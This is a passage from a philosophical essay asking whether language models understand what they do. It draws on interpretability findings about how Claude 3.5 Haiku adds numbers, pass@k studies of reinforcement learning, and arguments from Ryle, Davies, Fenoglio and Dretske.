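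Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that reflects how the subject matter is organised and would reliably give correct results if the model used it. The model must have this structure, activate it and apply it correctly in that case, and the structure must control the output. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry controls the output. On this view, the random-journey taxi model understands Manhattan fairly deeply, but the hold of that understanding is uncertain.

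### The criterion applied to the sum

In the addition case, the two paths reflect real facts about numbers, and together they determine the right answer. Each path is only a rough method, but the criterion allows several mechanisms to be sound jointly when none is sound alone. Both paths were active and working on the right numbers, and the change from 1995 to 1998 shows that the last-digit path can control an output. So the model understands what it is doing when it adds 36 and 59, provided that the paths are also reliable for other sums, which tracing a single sum can't establish.

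Whether the model's explanation showed understanding depends on the task. If the task was to describe a correct way of adding, the model did it well. If the task was to say how it had got 95, its output was wrong, so by this criterion it did not understand what it was doing. The model would then have understood what it was doing when it added but not when it explained how it had added. Queloz and Beckmann accept such results because they attribute understanding only for a particular task. The result also seems less odd when compared with Ryle's wits, who couldn't state the rules of their own jokes, though unlike the model, they presumably didn't confidently state the wrong rules.

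A defender of the ability-based account will notice that the criterion already includes abilities. Circuitry is sound only if it *would* give correct results over a range of cases, and its hold depends on how reliably it does so. The criterion also requires that the success come from structure that reflects the subject matter.

### Knowledge that a system can't state

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes more exactly the kind of structure that might be needed. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which guides what a system does but can't simply be read off as a stated rule. She uses three conditions that the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990.

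1. The system's inputs and outputs mean something. In a language model they are words, so this is easily met.
2. Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism inside the system produces them all. If a model answers "Paris" to ten differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, the same mechanism should be at work each time. Davies called this causal systematicity.
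3. The inputs that belong together share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism.

The second condition separates LOOK-UP from EQUATION even when their answers agree. Changing one entry in LOOK-UP's table changes one answer, while changing the 9.8 in EQUATION's formula to 1.6, roughly the value for the Moon, changes every answer. Budding therefore treats interventions as the way to tell a common mechanism from a collection of memorised cases.

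Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replaces this condition with a weaker one, that inputs with similar meanings should have similar representations. Similar representations alone don't guarantee that a common mechanism handles the inputs, so she relies mostly on experiments that change a model. In one that she discusses, from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model then gave answers consistent with the new location even when questions were worded differently, as would be expected if one mechanism produced all the answers. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

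By these conditions, Claude 3.5 Haiku plausibly has tacit knowledge that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, since the same feature contributes to that result in sums, tables and references. The model also fluently stated the rule about carrying, but there is no sign that it used that rule. This is the reverse of what happens when people speak grammatically by following rules they can't state.

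A system can have tacit knowledge without understanding, as Budding's own example shows. A system could store the location of the Eiffel Tower in a single mechanism and know nothing else about towers or cities, much as Anna's son knew only that faulty wiring had caused the fire.

### Unwritten reasoning and the ability theorist's reply

All these examples come from small or superseded models. Models can also reason without writing anything down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it identified Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. An examiner who relies on a model's written steps to follow its thinking is then in much the same position as someone watching Ryle's silent thinker. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards may not help, as the case of 36 and 59 shows. Researchers cannot read the whole process from the activations either. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful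 case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that the leading models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full.

If understanding were a matter of having the right mechanisms, we would therefore often be unable to tell whether a leading model understands something, however well it performed. Supporters of a model-based account can accept this, since whether a model understands may be a fact that is hard to discover. Defenders of the ability-based account reply instead that circuits are what Kenny called the vehicle of an ability. Circuits explain how a system can do something and help us predict when it will fail, but the understanding is still the ability.

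The addition case shows how useful such predictions could be. If the rough path were out by 6, giving 89 for 36 + 59, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. So we should expect the model's mistakes to include answers that are wrong by exactly ten. A pupil who forgot to carry would also write 85, so that mistake alone wouldn't show which method was used. But the pupil would go wrong only in sums that need carrying, while the model could also go wrong in sums that don't. An examiner who knew about the two paths would know to test both kinds of sum.

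The reply also fits the taxi model, whose map didn't help when the model lost track of its location. It explains why researchers check circuits against performance, too. They could call the two paths a way of adding only because the paths produce correct sums.

The harder case is still a LOOK-UP detailed enough to match EQUATION's answers. If EQUATION can change 9.8 to 1.6 in its own formula when told that it is on the Moon, it can do something that LOOK-UP can't, and the ability-based account can explain why it understands more. If only an engineer can make the change, the formula is more convenient for the engineer, but it is less obvious that EQUATION itself understands more than the table does.

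## Whether language models learn in the required sense

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths that formed during training, whereas engineers designed the method a pocket calculator uses. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on how a system acquired its abilities might therefore treat the model and the calculator differently. But some people who say that a thinker must have learned to think mean only that training produced the ability. Others mean that a thinker must still be learning, or that it must have been a pupil in a practice it shares with others. A language model could meet one of these requirements and fail another.

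### Practice with an answer key

Pretraining clearly gives a model abilities it lacked, since a network with random weights can't write a sentence. The dispute is about what reinforcement learning adds. In the relevant form, a pretrained "base model" writes several attempts at a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable and failures less probable, without showing the model how to solve the problem.

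If the model afterwards gets more problems right at the first attempt, it may have gained new abilities, or it may only have become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.05), its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is about 99%. A model that nearly always fails a problem may therefore be almost certain to solve it given enough attempts.

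Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving one within 100 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

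The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained versions could, and they gave a high probability to the trained versions' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was already in the base models. Distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

This method can count lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school maths problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 they checked, so luck explains little of its success there.

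### Old skills in new combinations

The main reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models acquire new skills this way. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports their finding with an experiment in a small artificial language, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

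Other experiments suggest that the model must already have seen some combinations of skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had studied two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had studied only the separate skills did not improve.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found even less benefit from reinforcement learning. Their models wrote short programs to transform coloured grids, a task the base model couldn't do at all. After training on 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs, a model could solve about 18% of new two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then added about two percentage points, but this gain disappeared when the models with and without it were each given 512 attempts. A model trained only on one-step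 programs solved at most 1% of the two-step tasks after reinforcement learning.

The choice of examples mattered much more. A single command, a half-turn, has the same effect as flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right. When all the two-step examples had shortcuts like this, the model solved at most 1% of new tasks. The lessons given to Hans the horse also allowed a shortcut.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning may fail to get started on hard problems. A common method gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and compares it with the other attempts at the same problem:

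advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A tennis pupil who serves into the net every time and hears only "fault" is in much the same position.

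In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained their models on worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve, then trained them with reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems the models could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

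Models that use tools may gain more from practice alone. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, it had to find the director's name and then use that name in a second search. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and failed to solve one that the base model had solved.

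This is weak evidence of new abilities. On 100 maths problems not covered in training, the model also gained three and lost three, presumably by chance. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time, so a problem it "can't solve" may be one it solves rarely. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) has the same difficulty. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, but a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would get all eight wrong about two times in three. Even by this generous standard, the study finds that reinforcement learning mostly makes models finish in time and answer reliably, and rarely lets them solve new problems.

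*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the limits of reinforcement learning depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. That seems right. Most of these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, so we can't tell from them how much the leading companies gain from much longer training.

### When is an ability new?

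Whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable depends on how often we decide a system must succeed before we say it can do something. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token, so it has some chance of producing any solution, including one to a problem far beyond it. If one success in unlimited attempts were enough for an ability, reinforcement learning could never create a new one, and someone typing at random would be able to prove any theorem.

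Becoming more reliable is also a large part of what people mean by learning a skill. Suppose an archer hits the target once in twenty shots, trains for a year, and then hits it nine times in ten. We would say she had learned something, even though she could already hit the target, because she has gained the control that a skill requires. The base model is like the archer before her training, except that it may be unable to tell which of its hundred attempts is the good one.

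The dispute does matter to a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved models' arithmetic by changing which outputs they were likely to produce, without reshaping how they represented errors internally. On that account, the training may have improved performance without deepening understanding.

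But the dispute doesn't affect the simplest requirement about an ability's history, which is that training produced it. If reinforcement learning didn't produce a model's ability to reason, pretraining did, because the model couldn't reason before training.

### Still learning

Ryle said that a skilled performer is still learning. This requirement seems hard for a language model to meet, because developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, and the weights then stay the same however many conversations it has. Chen and colleagues describe such systems as "frozen".

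A model with fixed weights can still change its behavior during a conversation. If a user invents a card game and explains the rules, the model can play it, and if the user points out an illegal move, the model can avoid that move from then on. The conversation so far is part of the model's input, so it affects the activations even though the weights stay the same. A new conversation starts without the rules or the correction, unless the system has saved notes that the model can read.

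*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested whether models can use examples in the prompt to work out a task that combines skills. Success depended heavily on whether a model recognised that the task was a combination and matched each skill to the right step.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning over a longer period. It puts a system into simple video games without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to discover both by trying things, then use what it has learned on harder levels. When the foundation released sample games in July 2025, people could finish them, but the leading models of the time made almost no progress. Those models have since been replaced, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. The design is still useful because it measures how much a system improves during the test, while most benchmarks measure only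 what it could already do.

Developers can also keep training a model after its release, but Cai and colleagues note that adding a new specialised behaviour can make the model forget earlier knowledge and reasoning skills if the developers don't control the mixture of training data. A company that trains a new version every few months avoids some of this risk. In that case the series of versions learns from experience, but the model that a user is talking to will never benefit from the user's corrections.

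Whether any of this satisfies Ryle depends on how strictly we read him. On the more plausible reading, a learner only has to respond to how its performance is going, and a model does this when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the right line. But the model does not retain what it learned afterwards, as Ryle's mountaineer does when he remembers the next day which technique worked on the ice.

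Understanding probably does not require lasting improvement. The English musician Clive Wearing lost the ability to form lasting memories after a brain infection in 1985. He could still play the piano and conduct, though he soon forgot having done so. Some people with amnesia do improve with practice, but suppose that Wearing's playing had stopped improving. We would still say that he understood music, even though he could no longer learn new pieces.

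Fixed weights are a reason to deny that a model can gain lasting new understanding, but a much weaker reason to deny that it understands what it has already learned.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

A different objection is that training isn't the right kind of teaching. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) develops Wittgenstein's view of understanding as an ability, and says that the rules for using words "need to be learned, and thus taught". When we say that a pupil has understood, we mark the point at which the teaching succeeded. "Taught" doesn't follow from "learned", since Ryle's boy learned chess by watching. But it is plausible that people judge understanding from within a practice of teaching and correction, and this raises the question of whether a machine can be a pupil.

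Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models are not pupils in the relevant sense. We can set out his argument as follows.

1. Producing outputs that fit a rule is different from following the rule. Following it means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does, and ask one to justify it.
2. To take part, one must undertake commitments. Others can then challenge them and impose sanctions, and one bears the consequences.
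3. A language model does none of this. People decide whether its outputs are correct, and people are accountable for using them.
4. A model therefore conforms to rules without following them. Understanding is a status conferred within a practice, and the model doesn't have it.

Suppose an accountant and a language model make the same mistake when adding up a company's costs. The accountant has to explain herself and may lose her job. The model may produce an apology, but the person who relied on its figures has to answer for the mistake.

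Fenoglio doesn't think better models would change this, because the argument is about the model's position, not its capabilities. In his words, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

The argument is persuasive about responsibility but less so about understanding, because communities can refuse people a standing they deserve. Courts in the American South once refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants. An enslaved witness understood what she had seen as well as anyone else did, even though the court would not hear her. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people still belonged to a practice of giving and asking for reasons, because they held one another to account. That is true, but we don't need to know it to see that the court's refusal didn't affect what the witness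 understood.

The ability-based account does need a shared practice, but only to make 1004 a mistake after 1000. Something can meet a practice's standard without belonging to the practice. People's arithmetic shaped the text a model learned from and the answers developers checked it against, so we have a reason to count 1004 as the model's mistake, whether or not anyone can hold the model responsible for it.

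Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, agrees that language models don't understand language but says that they "do" it, because they capture human practices. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a builder who trains a child to bring a slab when he calls "slab!" At first the child may only connect the sound with an activity, without knowing that there is a kind of thing called a slab. The builder mistakenly assumes that the child thinks as he does, and by acting on that assumption he teaches the child to think that way. If Wallis is right, adults treat children as members of the practice before they qualify, so a child can start learning without being a full member. This doesn't show that a model treated the same way would develop as the child does.

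### A code that nobody taught

Some machines learn to communicate without human teachers or human text. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simple agents. Each agent could see only its own state but had to know its partner's state to succeed at a shared task. In each round of ten steps, they could send each other any of seven symbols, which initially meant nothing. Through reinforcement learning, the agents came to use the symbols mainly to report their own states.

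Each agent also had a line that repeated back what it had sent. The agents learned to detect when this echo differed from the message they had been trying to send. The researchers supplied the line but did not program the agents to make this comparison.

On Melser's theory, these agents have a better claim to thinking than a pocket calculator, because they learned by doing something together. Fenoglio would still deny that they follow rules. He says the conventions that groups of models developed in other experiments are only stable patterns until people adopt them as norms.

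Fenoglio is probably right that these agents lack something. One agent can fail to coordinate with the other, but it can't object to how the other uses a symbol or ask it for a reason. The researchers set the standard of success when they chose the reward. However, Fenoglio's reason would apply equally to agents that argued about their symbols and corrected one another for years. It is hard to see why their arguments would need human approval to count as a practice, when people's arguments don't need outside approval.

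### Words that reach the world through other people

Critics of language models often object that a system trained on text has had no contact with what the text describes. Some philosophers reply that the people who wrote the text supply that contact. As Chen and colleagues explain, a person today can refer to Napoleon because she belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. On this view, a model's "Napoleon" and "strawberry" refer to the man and the fruit because the model learned the words from people connected to what they name.

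Critics say that to understand, a model needs senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. Requiring senses is more plausible for strawberries, which most English speakers have tasted, than for prime numbers or for Napoleon, whom no living person has met.

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and Chen and colleagues point out that this weakens the connection to the world even when it improves performance. Maths is something of an exception, because a program can check an answer whether a person or a model wrote it.

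Even a good connection determines only what a word is about. Anna's son, for example, was talking about real wiring, but he didn't understand why it had started a fire.

### Meaning for the system itself

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason to care about learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that only learning can make an internal state mean something to the system that has it.

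1. A state can carry information without meaning anything to its owner. A tree's rings indicate its age, but this makes no difference to what the tree does.
2. For a state to mean something to a system, what it indicates must help explain why the system behaves as it does.
3. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip controls the heating because an engineer knew what its bending indicated and connected it accordingly. The meaning explains what the engineer did.
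4. Learning needs no such engineer. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly and is sick will avoid butterflies with that pattern. The state in its brain that indicates the pattern now controls its behaviour *because* of what the state indicates.
5. Therefore only states that have gained their control over behaviour through learning mean something to the system itself.

The argument gives a principled reason to distinguish Claude 3.5 Haiku from the calculator. Training, not an engineer, connected the model's last-digit feature to answers ending in 5, presumably because relying on that feature made the model's predictions more accurate. Engineers did choose the goal of accurate prediction, but parents and teachers also choose what to reward in children.

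It is harder to say what such a state means. In pretraining, a feature gains influence because it helps predict text, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for pre-eclampsia may indicate the disease, or only the way people write about it. The two usually occur together, since doctors write about the disease when they find it, but they might not in a patient whose illness doesn't match the written descriptions. The same problem arises in animals. Hans's lessons gave some state in his brain control over his hoof, but that state indicated that people's heads had moved, not that he had reached the right sum.

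The argument is weakest on abilities that animals are born with. Dretske held that natural selection explains why a species has a certain wiring, but that this doesn't make the wiring's meaning explain what an individual animal does. On his view, the newly hatched chicks that went to the right screen were guided by states that meant nothing to them, at least where learning had played no part. Others who tie meaning to a state's function disagree, and Chen and colleagues mention accounts on which either learning or natural selection can supply that function. If natural selection is enough, it isn't obvious why deliberate design wouldn't be.

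Dretske's requirement concerns the past, so a model whose weights are now fixed can still meet it. So can a copy of the model, which is what a user normally talks to, even if it runs on a computer that took no part in the training. The copy has its weights because the original learned them, so what the original's states indicated still explains what the copy does. A computer that happened to generate the same weights at random would give the same answers, but it would not meet the requirement because, like Swampman, it would have no such history.
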